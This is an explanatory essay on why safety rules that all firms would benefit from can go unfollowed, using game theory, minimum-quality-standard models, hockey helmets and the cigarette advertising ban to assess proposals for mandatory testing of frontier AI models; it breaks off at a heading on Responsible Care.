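# Pareto-improving safety standards and coordination failure among AI developers

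## Why a rule that every firm wants can go unfollowed

A safety rule is a Pareto improvement for the firms in an industry if it leaves at least one better off and none worse off. Firms often don't follow such a rule on their own, because each gains by breaking it while others comply, or fears that its rivals will break it. Game theorists have studied failures of this kind since the early 1950s. The problem became a practical one for artificial intelligence in 2026, when the heads of several companies that build the most capable AI systems asked governments to bind all of them by law, including their own companies. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on 30 November 2026. Two days later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first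 essay on the subject had brought "no new laws, no real enforcement."

The best-known illustration comes from ice hockey. After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a stick to the head in 1969, *Newsweek* looked into why professionals still played without helmets. Thomas Schelling, an economist, used the players' answers to open *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), a study of either-or choices. Bobby Hull of Chicago blamed vanity. Many players believed that a helmet would make them less effective, and some feared ridicule from opponents. One player admitted that it was foolish not to wear a helmet but said he went without "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Green's team-mate Don Awrey was shaken by the injury and said he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody thought, but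 Schelling noted that Boston television viewers could see he still played without one.

Later retellings go further. A 2005 Taipei Times column says that hockey players almost always favoured a helmet rule in secret ballots, but it gives no source, and Schelling's paper reports no ballot. Gray's *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule* describes resistance to the helmet and notes that the National Hockey League acted only in 1979, eleven years after a player, Bill Masterton, died of a head injury from a game. According to Vintage Detroit's *A short, heads-up history of the Hockey helmet*, the requirement covered only players who joined the league after 1 June 1979, so veterans could still play without a helmet. It is therefore too strong to say that every player wanted the rule, but many who went bareheaded would probably have accepted it. It is still puzzling that they went bareheaded, since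 nothing stopped any of them from buying a helmet.

The column's explanation is based on relative performance. A player without a helmet improves his team's odds because he sees and hears a little better, or intimidates opponents a little more. If he cares enough about winning, he accepts the extra danger. When the others do the same, the advantage cancels out, and everyone faces more risk with the same odds of winning as before. A rule requiring all of them to wear helmets therefore doesn't deprive any team of an advantage.

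The bareheaded players were in an equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing only his own choice. A helmet requirement without exemptions would have been a uniform rule, which imposes the same obligation on everyone it covers. The league could also have given it binding enforcement, meaning enough detection and penalties to leave anyone who breaks a rule worse off. Detection is easy in hockey because a referee can see who isn't wearing a helmet, but it is harder for outsiders to tell whether an AI company's engineers ran a test.

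A rule that every firm wants may still harm other people. Schelling warned in a footnote that, for people caught in such a situation, organising themselves is "their problem, not necessarily ours." His examples include racketeers enforcing a code of silence and conspirators organising a monopoly. A price cartel has the same structure as the helmet case. Every seller earns more if all keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the rest, and customers are better off when the cartel collapses. Support from every firm in an industry is therefore some evidence that a rule is a Pareto improvement for the firms, but no evidence that consumers or outsiders gain. A safety rule may also cost every firm money and still be well worth having for everyone else.

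### Two firms and one test

Take two firms, A and B, that each choose whether to test a product for dangerous faults before selling it. Testing takes time, so a firm that skips it while its rival tests gets to market first and takes customers. If both skip, neither has a head start, and both face more accidents and warier buyers than if both had tested. Some invented profit figures will do for this:

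| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **A skips** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If B tests, A earns 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. A therefore earns 1 more by skipping, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both skip and earn 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would earn if both tested.

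This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by not complying whatever the others do, though all would rather everyone complied than no one did. Schelling separates a choice's effect on the person who makes it, the internality, from its effect on the other person, the externality. In the example, testing costs a firm 1 and raises its rival's profit by 2, whether or not the rival tests. When both firms skip testing, each saves 1 but loses the 2 it would have gained from the other's testing, so each firm's profit falls from 3 to 2.

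Talking does not help much here. Suppose the two chief executives promise each other that their firms will test. If A believes B will keep the promise, A does better by skipping its own tests, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. This can happen even if neither executive is malicious, just as Awrey was presumably sincere in what he said about the helmet.

Now suppose a law requires both firms to test and is enforced by inspections and fines. The expected penalty for skipping is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Skipping was worth 1 extra, so any expected penalty above 1 makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. If the expected penalty is 1.5, a firm that skips while its rival tests nets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by testing. If both skip, each nets 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by testing alone. Both firms therefore test, and each earns 3.

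The general condition is:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

If inspectors catch every breach, a fine just above 1 is enough. If they catch one in four, the fine has to exceed 4, because a quarter of 4 is exactly 1. At one in ten it has to exceed 10. Those are big fines for a gain of 1. Even at one in four, the fine is larger than everything a lone skipper earns, and a firm cannot pay more than it has, so where inspectors miss most breaches, raising the fine will sooner or later stop working and only better inspection is left. (How actual fines for AI developers compare with the gains is a separate question.)

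If the penalty is large enough, both firms comply, so neither pays it and each collects 3. The mandate is a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise credible by removing the gain from breaking it. A firm can therefore sensibly ask for a penalty on itself, as long as its rival faces the same one. If inspections and paperwork take 0.4 from each firm, both end up with 2.6, which is still more than the 2 they would get without the law. If they take more than 1, the firms would be better off without the law, even if both comply.

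Which firms the law covers matters as much as the size of the fine. If the penalty applies only to A, then A tests, B skips testing, and A earns 1, half of the 2 it earned with no law. If the penalty applies to both firms, A earns more than it did with no law. A company can therefore consistently oppose a rule that binds only itself and lobby for the same rule across its industry.

Schelling lists enforceable contracts, along with coercion, among the ways out, so the firms might try to write the penalty into a private contract. But competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, and AI developers currently face this obstacle. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, that Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver so that the companies can coordinate.

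### When information is enough

In a variant of this example, a firm that skips testing while its rival tests earns 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because buyers shun an untested product once a tested one is on sale. Everything else stays the same.

If B tests, A earns 3 by testing and 2.5 by skipping, so A tests. If B skips, A earns 1 by testing and 2 by skipping, so A skips. Each firm wants to comply if the other does, and not otherwise, and that makes it an assurance game. It has two equilibria where the prisoner's dilemma has one: both firms test, or both skip. Many writers call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. (The usage is not settled. A reference entry hosted by EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, keeps "assurance game" for a narrower set of cases.)

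Neither firm in this game gains by skipping tests if its rival tests, but each may doubt that the other will. If A thinks B will test with probability p, testing brings A an average of 1 + 2p and skipping brings 2 + 0.5p, so testing is better only if p is above two thirds. A firm that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to test will still skip, because it loses more by testing alone than it gains by testing alongside its rival. Two well-meaning firms can therefore go for years without testing, getting 2 each, while each waits for the other. Schelling describes people trapped like this, none willing to move first without confidence that enough others will follow.

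Schelling also explains how the two kinds of game differ in practice. Some improvements enforce themselves once people agree on them or confidently expect them, while others need coercion, an enforceable contract or some way to make each person's choice conditional on everyone else's. In an assurance game, communication may be enough, because nobody has a reason to make the wrong choice once everyone expects the right one. But A has to be able to believe what B tells it. A's testing raises B's profit whether or not B tests, so B's promise to test is little evidence that it will. Published results, or an outside inspector who can confirm them, would be stronger evidence. Schelling similarly remarks that reliable checks for concealed weapons could help even where nobody could prohibit the weapons themselves.

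How much law is needed depends on which game the firms are in. A statute that only made each firm's testing visible, with no fine for skipping, could move an assurance game from 2 each to 3 each. It would do nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where A would know for certain that B tests and would still get 4 by skipping. Likewise, an expected penalty of 0.5 for skipping would not change the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma, because skipping would still yield 0.5 more than testing. In the assurance game, it would lower how confident A must be that B will test from two thirds to one third, which may well be enough to get both firms to test.

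It is hard to tell the two games apart from outside, because firms that are stuck all skip the safety measure in both. One would have to know what a firm would do if it were sure that its rivals complied. The hockey players' statements fit both games. The player who went without a helmet "because the other guys don't" seems to be describing an assurance game, while the players who thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage are describing a prisoner's dilemma. The league may have had both kinds of player at the same time.

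Schelling adds that a rule can change the payoffs just by existing, an effect the figures leave out. A hockey player who chose to wear a helmet might look timid, he observes, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, investors might take a company's voluntary delay for extra testing as a sign of trouble with the product, but they would have little reason to if the law imposed the same delay on every company.

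### When one firm does better without the rule

Now suppose the two firms differ, and A is a market leader that earns 5 when neither firm tests and 4 when both do, perhaps because testing slows down the one thing it does better than B. B still earns 2 when neither tests and 3 when both do. The rule is no longer a Pareto improvement for the firms, because it leaves A worse off.

A large enough penalty would still make both firms test, but nobody could defend the law as something that A secretly wanted. With these figures, a side payment could not leave both firms better off either. Together they earn 7 with or without the rule, so if B gave A its entire gain of 1, both would be back where they started. The case for the rule would have to rest on protecting people outside the industry, such as customers and bystanders, whom an untested product might hurt. That can be a very good case, but it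 is different from arguing that every firm wants the rule, and a firm in A's position will fight the rule or try to rewrite it.

Exemptions are one way to deal with a firm like this. The league's grandfather clause exempted the players likely to mind the rule most, which no doubt made it easier to pass. But it also let veterans play without helmets against newcomers who had to wear them. If playing without a helmet is an advantage, the exemption gives it to the veterans.

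### Firms that meet again

The two firms in the table choose once, but real competitors face each other release after release. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that repetition lets a player use today's move to reward or punish what the other did before. Firms might then keep a promise without any law to enforce it.

Go back to the prisoner's dilemma, with 4 for a lone skipper, and let the firms play it every period. Each adopts a harsh policy: test as long as the other has always tested, and after a single breach skip for ever. A firm that breaks ranks gains 1 straight away, 4 instead of 3. From the next period on it earns 2 instead of 3, so it loses 1 in every period that follows. Let d stand for the value today of one unit of profit next period. The future losses add up to

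d + d² + d³ + … = d / (1 − d)

and this sum is at least 1, the immediate gain, whenever d is one half or more. At exactly one half the losses come to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which makes 1, and the firm is indifferent. Above that it prefers to keep testing. The threat is believable too, in the narrow sense that once a rival has switched to skipping for good, skipping is the best reply.

A threshold of one half is easy to meet, since a company with ordinary patience values next year's profit at about nine tenths of this year's. So if repeated play fails to sustain a safety practice, the cause is probably something other than impatience.

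A rule that every firm wants may go unfollowed because breaches take time to detect. If a breach stays hidden for two periods instead of one, the firm that cheats collects the extra profit of 1 twice before its rival retaliates, and the required value of d rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Longer lags raise it further. The rule may also fail because the contest could end. The value a firm puts on next period's profit depends on how likely it is to face the same rivals again, so a firm that gives this only a 40 per cent chance has a d of at most 0.4, however patient it is. If both firms know which round is the last, both will skip the rule in that round because nobody can retaliate afterwards. The threat of retaliation is then empty in the round before, and so on back to the start. People do not always reason like that. In an early experiment by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, sophisticated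 subjects who played a repeated game did not defect every time, although Nash, commenting on a draft, cautioned Flood and Dresher about what followed from this result.

The threat of retaliation is also less credible when the rule concerns safety. If one firm releases an untested product, its rival punishes it by releasing untested products too, indefinitely. This hurts the rival and, worse, people who have no part in the dispute. The rival therefore has good reason to forgive the breach and resume cooperation, and a firm that expects forgiveness has less to fear from breaking the rule.

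Repetition also turns a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. If d is 0.75 and profits are averaged over time, with each later period given less weight in line with d, two firms that both follow the harsh policy earn 3. A firm that always skips against a rival that follows the policy earns 4 once and 2 in every later period, which averages 2.5, the same figure that produced the assurance game before. Testing is now the best reply to a rival that tests and retaliates, but skipping is still the best reply to a rival that always skips. The forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* argues, roughly, that its title is true because many situations that look like one-off dilemmas involve repetition, reputations or contracts. If that describes AI developers, their problem is mostly a lack of confidence in each other, and a modest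 law might solve it. If breaches are hard to see or a single win is decisive, the one-off table describes their situation better.

### Testing a frontier AI model

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Any law has to define this in terms that a regulator can check. Anthropic (2026) proposed a definition in a policy framework in June. It would cover a company that trains models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic steps in training) and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The proposal comes from a firm that it would bind.

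OpenAI writes on its policy page that frontier laboratories currently "largely set their own rules" for these risks. Anthropic's framework would require a covered developer to test its models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of human control over the system, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The developer would also have to publish a summary of the results when it releases a markedly more capable model, publish a report on its overall level of risk at least every six months, and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Starting within six months of the law's enactment, at least one outside evaluator with no financial stake in the company would examine its most capable models, read the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it.

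Under the framework, a government agency could seek fines from developers that fail to run the required evaluations, and the fines would grow with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic offers more than one option for the power to stop a dangerous model. In one, the agency could bar a developer from deploying further covered models until it corrects a violation, though the agency might have to go to court to do so. The agency would have to hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards, which comes close to the definition of a uniform rule.

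In an essay that same month, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and argued for mandatory technical testing modeled on that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies US aircraft. His 30 November essay goes further. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* lists among its proposals outside evaluators embedded in the companies, government authority to halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a developer may use its latest model to help train the next. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), developers would also have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model inside the company.

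Most of these obligations slow a developer down, as testing does to the lone tester in the example. Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and he called such a delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic accepted the delay with no law requiring it, which is hard to reconcile with a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which no firm holds back alone. But the restraint was partial, because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei said makes up for some of the lost time. OpenAI had also recently delayed work of its own.

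### Five conditions

Mandatory testing for frontier developers has the same structure as the helmet rule only if five separate claims are true. The evidence for some may be much better than for others.

1. **Every firm gains if all comply.** This fails if some developer is in the position of the leader that goes from 5 to 4, or if the costs of compliance eat up the gain. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, thinks that they would for smaller companies. He calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by regulated firms to serve their own interest, often against smaller rivals, and argues that the fixed costs are ones that "big labs can absorb".

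2. **Each firm is tempted to defect or fears that others will.** If neither is the case, developers would test without a law, and a mandate adds only paperwork. Which of the two it is decides whether penalties are necessary or whether credible information would do.

3. **Voluntary promises do not cure this.** Repeated dealings and reputation can hold an industry to its word. Whether they do so among AI developers depends on how soon a breach comes to light and on how much the companies think they could win with a single decisive lead.

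4. **A mandate can make defection unprofitable.** The chance of detection multiplied by the penalty has to exceed what a developer gains by cutting corners. For a company that believes it is close to a commanding lead, that gain could be very large.

5. **The mandate reaches the rivals that matter.** Developers abroad may lie outside it, and so may small ones at home. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would spare many of the companies Sacks is worried about, but a company that the law spares is also one that it does not bind. Safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen note, have long pointed to the dangers of smaller models, especially ones that anybody can download and modify. With more than two firms, much depends on how many have to comply before compliance pays those that do.

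## When a minimum standard raises every firm's profit

In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm earns 3 when both test and 2 when neither does, but those figures are assumptions. Whether a real rule would raise every firm's profit depends on how the firms compete, what safety costs them and what buyers know about it. Economists have studied this since the early 1990s with models of a minimum standard, or floor, which is a legal lower limit on quality or safety. In most of these models at least one firm earns less under the standard, and in some they all do.

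### How a floor changes competition

The standard model has two firms and many buyers. The buyers agree on which product is better, but some will pay more for quality than others. Each firm chooses its quality, then its price. If both chose the same quality, buyers would take the cheaper product, and the firms would undercut each other until neither could recover its development costs. One firm therefore chooses high quality and the other low quality. Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, trace this idea to a 1982 paper by Shaked and Sutton. The gap in quality lets both firms charge more, because the high-quality firm has little reason to cut its price for buyers who care mostly about cost.

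Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, added a minimum standard to this model. He treated quality as a fixed cost, so a better product costs more to develop but no more per copy. The standard is set between the qualities the two firms originally chose, so only the lower-quality firm has to improve its product. Once it does, buyers can more easily substitute one product for the other, and price competition intensifies. The higher-quality firm then improves its product too, but this only partly restores the quality gap, and prices fall relative to quality.

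Ronnen finds that more people buy and every consumer gains, including those who would have bought a product that exceeded the minimum standard. A well-chosen standard also raises total welfare, the sum of what firms and consumers gain. He adds that the case for a minimum standard is stronger for safety products, because their use benefits people besides the buyer.

According to Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, a minimum standard in Ronnen's model lowers the higher-quality firm's profit and raises the lower-quality firm's. The higher-quality firm loses because it spends more on development and faces a closer competitor. The lower-quality firm gains because the law commits it to a quality that it could not credibly promise. If it only announced a better product, it would be tempted to go back to its old one, and its rival would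 have no reason to raise its own quality.

The lower firm's gain can also be very small. Suppose that buyers' willingness to pay for a unit of quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that developing a quality of s costs s²/2. With no floor, the firms choose qualities of about 0.253 and 0.048. A floor of 0.06 raises the lower firm's quality to 0.06 and the higher firm's to only 0.255, so the gap narrows from 0.205 to 0.195 and both products become about 4 per cent cheaper per unit of quality. The higher firm's profit falls by 8 per cent and the lower firm's by 6 per cent. With these costs, the lower firm gains only if the floor is less than 1 per cent above the quality it would have chosen anyway, and a stricter floor reduces both firms' profits.

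### When quality raises the cost of every unit

Higher quality often raises the cost of each unit sold, because it takes better components or more labour. *Duopoly and quality standards* (Crampes and Hollander, 1995) studied that case. Later accounts agree that a minimum standard helps the lower-quality firm and hurts the higher-quality one, but they disagree about its effects on everyone else. Ecchia and Lambertini (1995), in *Minimum Quality Standards and Collusion*, report that total welfare always rises in the model. The lower-quality firm's customers gain, but the other firm's customers gain only if the quality gap narrows enough. Napel and Oldehaver report that the standard can widen the gap and reduce total welfare.

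Ecchia and Lambertini also solve their own model, in which quality raises unit costs, every consumer buys and the regulator picks the standard that maximises total welfare. Without a standard, the two firms earn equal profits before fixed costs. If each earns 100, the standard raises the low-quality firm's profit to 118 and cuts the high-quality firm's to 36, so total profit falls from 200 to 154. The low-quality firm's market share rises from 50 to 64 per cent. They assume a penalty large enough to make the low-quality firm comply. The penalty is necessary even though the standard raises that firm's profit, because once its rival has raised its own quality, the low-quality firm would earn still more by dropping below the standard.

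### When firms compete on quantity

The firms in these models set prices, whereas in models of Cournot competition they decide how much to supply and the price adjusts until everything sells. Lambertini and Tampieri (2011) note in *Vertical Differentiation in a Cournot Industry* that Cournot competition suits industries with tight limits on capacity, such as car making. It may also suit AI developers when they are short of computing power.

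Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards Under Cournot Competition*, found that even a mild standard lowers total welfare when firms compete on quantity. Napel and Oldehaver prove why for a simple version with quadratic development costs. The higher-quality firm still improves its product in response to the standard, but by at most about 0.055 units for each unit the lower-quality firm has to add. That improvement draws customers away from the lower-quality firm, whereas under price competition it gave that firm some relief from a price war. Both firms therefore lose. Consumers as a group gain, but by less than the firms lose, and some who care little about quality stop buying. A standard set at roughly twice the quality the lower-quality firm would have chosen eliminates that firm's profit.

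Pezzino adds a third firm and finds that, under quantity competition, a mild standard reduces the profits of all three, though the lowest-quality firm's loss is close to zero. Domestic welfare also falls, but he notes that this may turn into a gain if some of the firms are foreign.

| Model | How firms compete | Higher-quality firm | Lower-quality firm | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronnen | Price; quality is a fixed cost | Loses | Gains if the floor is mild | Rises if the floor is well chosen |
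| Crampes and Hollander | Price; quality raises unit cost | Loses | Gains | Later accounts disagree |
| Ecchia and Lambertini | Price; quality raises unit cost | Loses | Gains | Rises |
| Valletti | Quantity; quality is a fixed cost | Loses | Loses | Falls |
| Pezzino (three firms) | Quantity; quality is a fixed cost | Loses | Loses | Falls |

When two firms compete on price, a minimum standard roughly moves profit from the higher-quality firm to the lower-quality one, but total profit can fall. It falls in the price model that Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (1998) analyse in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, and in Valletti's model, where both firms lose. The higher-quality firm also may not improve its product. *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* describes a market where products also differ in ways unrelated to quality, and where the higher-quality firm responds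 to a standard by lowering its own quality. Farzin and Akao (2013), in *Environmental quality in a differentiated duopoly facing a minimum quality standard*, conclude that the effects are ambiguous in general and depend on how similar the products are, what quality costs each firm and how large their market shares are.

An AI developer that already tests more thoroughly than a proposed law would require corresponds to the higher-quality firm in these models. In all five models in the table, that firm loses when the law makes its rivals' products more like its own. If such a developer asks for the law anyway, it may care about more than profit, it may hope to raise its rivals' costs, or the models may leave out something important about the industry, such as how little buyers know. Buyers in these models can see quality before they pay, while most customers of an AI company cannot judge how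 carefully it tested for dangerous capabilities.

### A reputation that firms share

Someone who gets sick from a tomato usually can't find out which farm grew it, so she may avoid all tomatoes for a while. McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2009), in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, model markets of this kind. Buyers know only the average quality of what is on sale, and every firm receives the same price. A firm that improves its product pays the whole cost of the improvement but raises the average only in proportion to its share of output. With n identical firms, each one improves its product only up to the point where

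(rise in price from one more unit of average quality) / n = cost of one more unit of its own quality

A single firm would take the whole effect on the price into account, but each of ten firms considers only a tenth of it, so quality falls.

Suppose there are three identical firms. Each extra unit of average quality adds 12 to the price, each extra unit of total output lowers the price by 1, and making one item of quality k costs k²/2. Without a standard, each firm chooses a quality of 4, makes 10 items and earns 100. If only one firm raised its quality to 8, average quality would rise by 4/3, which would add 16 to the price, but that firm's costs would rise by 24 an item. It would earn 8 less on each item, while each rival would earn 16 more on each item without changing its quality.

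A floor of 8 for all three firms raises each one's profit from 100 to 256. Each firm's output rises from 10 items to 16, and buyers gain too, because the firms have to offer better value to sell the extra output. Each firm's profit peaks at 324 with a floor of 12, then falls as the floor rises further, and any floor above 20 leaves the firms worse off than with no law. A standard that isn't too strict can therefore be a Pareto improvement for firms and consumers.

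The same paper covers goods that buyers can trace to a country but not to a firm. If one country sets a moderate standard for its exporters, their profits rise, those of unregulated exporters elsewhere fall, and every consumer gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, a law that bound only firm A halved A's profit, but here the regulated firms gain because buyers can tell their goods from those of their unregulated foreign rivals. McQuade and colleagues mention that in 1891 the US Congress, worried about the reputation of American meat abroad, sent inspectors to every slaughterhouse that prepared meat for export.

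These results assume that the firms are identical. If meeting the standard costs some firms much more than others, those firms may end up worse off or leave the market. In a trade model by Macedoni (2021), where buyers can't judge quality and firms differ, a minimum standard drives out the firms with the lowest quality.

Frontier developers sell under their own names, so the strict version of this model does not fit them. A weaker version might fit if an accident at one company damages the rest. For that to happen, a serious accident at one developer would have to lead customers of every developer to cut their spending, or governments to restrict the whole industry. If customers switched to a rival instead, the careless company would lose business to careful ones, and each developer would have a good reason of its own to test. How far the blame spreads also matters, because a developer that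 bears most of the losses from its own accidents has only a modest incentive to skimp on testing.

Buyers' inability to judge safety is not enough for a minimum standard to raise every firm's profit, because buyers may still remember which company's model caused harm. But serious accidents may be rare, so a careless developer could keep a good reputation for years. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the incentive to produce high quality*, shows another way quality can suffer when buyers can't observe it before they buy. A firm keeps its quality up only if its reputation earns a price premium worth protecting, and competition for customers can eliminate that premium. She argues that industry associations that can set standards and punish members may matter for this reason. For AI, evidence of this problem would be developers cutting prices to win market share and then cutting the safety work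 that customers can't see.

Better information could provide some of the benefits of a minimum standard. McQuade and colleagues prove that when labels let buyers sort firms into smaller groups, quality and profit rise at every firm and consumers gain. Published test results that buyers could understand and compare would have a similar effect on AI developers. If most buyers already had such results and trusted them, shared reputation would be a weak reason to mandate a standard.

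### When no firm upgrades alone

The Porter hypothesis, named after Michael Porter, holds that environmental regulation can make the firms subject to it more profitable. The usual objection is that a firm would not need a law to make it do something profitable. André, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Strategic quality competition and the Porter Hypothesis*, reply with a model based on the prisoner's dilemma. Two firms each choose between a standard product and a greener one, then compete on price. For some costs and consumer tastes, both choose the standard product even though both would earn more if both went green. A penalty for selling the standard product leads both firms to go green and earn more.

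Buyers in this model recognise and value the greener product, so the rise in profits does not depend on hidden quality or a shared reputation. André and colleagues find that consumers always gain from the standard when the greener product is also more cost-efficient to make. Otherwise, the price may rise by more than the improvement is worth to them.

Lambertini and Tampieri kept most of this set-up but let the firms compete on quantity, and the coordination failure disappeared. Suppose the green product is twice as good as the standard one and a firm's costs equal the square of its output. In a common unit, their formulas give each firm a profit of about 80 when both sell the standard product and 188 when both go green. If only one firm goes green, it earns 278 and its rival earns 60. Each firm therefore earns more by going green whatever its rival does, so no law is necessary.

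But in that example, higher quality doesn't raise the cost of making each item. Lambertini and Tampieri allow for development costs, and their result holds only if those costs are small enough. If developing the green product cost 120, each firm would still go green whatever its rival did, yet both would end up with 68 instead of 80. This is a prisoner's dilemma in the opposite direction, because the firms would like an agreement not to improve their products, which buyers would be right to fear. Quantity competition doesn't always remove the original trap either. Osang and Nandy (2003), in *Environmental Regulation of Polluting Firms*, find cases in which two firms competing on quantity both keep an old, dirty technology although both would earn more with a cleaner one.

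For AI developers to face this coordination failure, three conditions would have to hold. Customers would have to value thorough testing enough to spend more on AI once every leading model had it. A developer that tested alone would have to lose more, through delay and expense, than it gained from those customers. And the industry's extra revenue would have to exceed the full cost of testing. Surveys of business customers and sales data from developers that delayed a release could help test the first two conditions. The third is harder to test because it depends on what companies would earn in a market that doesn't yet exist.

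### A safety rule that works like a cartel

A rule can also raise every firm's profit by making all of them sell less. Maloney and McCormick (1982) applied this idea to pollution control in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*. Limits on pollution often limit output as well, so polluters may support a badly designed policy that gives them the market power of a cartel. André's (2015) survey of reasons why regulation might benefit firms, *Strategic Effects and the Porter Hypothesis*, includes these extra profits from scarcity, called "scarcity rents".

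Suppose two firms sell the same product, each item costs 10 to make, and the price is 130 minus total output. Without regulation, each firm makes 40 items, the price is 50, and each earns 1,600. Now suppose a pollution rule limits each firm to 30 items. The price rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,800, so each would still prefer the rule if complying cost it less than 200. Consumers lose 1,400 in total, while the two firms together gain 400 before compliance costs. The rule makes society poorer unless the reduction in pollution is worth more than the difference of 1,000 plus any compliance costs.

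Without the rule, the firms could not easily hold output at 30. If one stuck to 30, the other could make 45 items and earn 2,025. The firms therefore want binding enforcement. They also need some barrier to entry, since the high price would otherwise attract new competitors until the extra profit was gone.

A quality standard can raise every firm's profit without limiting output directly. McQuade and colleagues consider a product whose quality doesn't matter to buyers. A higher standard then only raises costs, but each firm's profit may still rise, because all the firms cut output together and the price goes up. This requires certain kinds of demand, for example from buyers who reduce their purchases very little when the price rises. With the straight-line demand in the example above, raising both firms' costs would lower both firms' profits.

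The US Department of Justice once objected to minimum quality standards for Michigan tart cherries because the proposal appeared to let an administrative board change the standards each year according to the size of the crop, which would have made them a way of controlling volume. McQuade and colleagues reply that the department presumably overlooked the low quality that results when shoppers cannot trace cherries to a farm. Their model suggests that changes in total output can help distinguish a standard that repairs a shared reputation from a disguised cartel. Output usually rises when a moderate standard repairs a shared reputation, while under a disguised cartel it falls and buyers get nothing they value in return.

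That test would be hard to apply to AI. A rule that delays new models, such as the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei has proposed, is meant to slow production of the most capable systems, so output would fall whether the rule protected the public or served a cartel. There would be stronger evidence of a cartel if developers raised prices or postponed price cuts on their existing models during a delay, if the length of the delay followed market conditions instead of test results, or if the rule kept out new competitors whose models posed little danger.

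## Other industries with and without sanctions

### The ban on cigarette advertising

A rule can also work like a cartel by making every firm spend less on taking customers from the others. The US ban on cigarette advertising on television and radio may be an example. According to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*, President Nixon signed it into law on 1 April 1970 and it took effect on 2 January 1971. In 1969, the manufacturers had offered to stop advertising on television and radio, and had asked Congress for an antitrust exemption so that they could do it together.

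The cigarette companies wanted an antitrust exemption because an agreement not to advertise is an agreement to compete less, and no company wanted to stop alone. If advertising mostly moves smokers from one brand to another, a company that stops advertising on air loses customers to those that continue. A law banning broadcast advertising achieved the same result as a private agreement without the legal risk. It was also easy to enforce, since anyone with a television could spot a violation.

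The companies had another reason to want to stop broadcast advertising together. *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* explains that from 1968 to 1970, a federal policy called the fairness doctrine required broadcasters to run one anti-smoking advertisement for every four cigarette advertisements. Suppose four companies each ran 100 advertisements a week, so stations had to run 100 anti-smoking ones. A company that quit alone would give up all its own advertising but remove only 25 of the anti-smoking advertisements, while all 100 would go if all four companies quit. A 1979 article from the Cato Institute noted that the anti-smoking advertisements had gone off the air along with the others, and called the ban "one of the neater examples of industry's using regulation for its own purposes".

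EBSCO reports that cigarette sales rose after the ban. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) may help explain why the ban did so little to reduce sales. It finds that advertising had no significant effect on demand for cigarettes before or after 1971, but stimulated competition between the companies before the ban. This resembles the helmet example, in which each side's effort cancels out the other's. The finding also suggests that the ban weakened competition, which would have benefited the sellers.

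The saving on advertising didn't last. *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (Qi, 2011) reports that the industry's advertising spending fell sharply straight after the ban, then passed its old level within five years. In the published version, a model of how the companies' advertising decisions develop over time attributes 74 per cent of the rebound to the dynamics of the industry and 26 per cent to learning, presumably about how to use the remaining media. The companies complied fully with the law, but it covered only broadcasting, so they could go on competing in print.

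The evidence is also mixed on whether the ban protected established companies. Holak and Reddy (1986), in *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban*, found that smokers became more sensitive to price, which would normally push companies to cut prices. But smokers also became more likely to stay with their usual brand, because they stopped hearing about new ones. Holak and Reddy therefore suggest that an advertising ban might keep new competitors out. Earlier restrictions may also have divided the industry. *The Industry Effects of Information and Regulation in the Cigarette Market*, a study of share prices from 1950 to 1965, found that federal limits on health claims and on advertising tar and nicotine content helped cigarette shares recover, but favoured the large companies.

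The established companies presumably earned more in the first year or two, because sales rose and advertising costs fell sharply. The evidence for later years is mixed. A company hoping to launch a new brand was probably worse off from the start.

### Responsible Care

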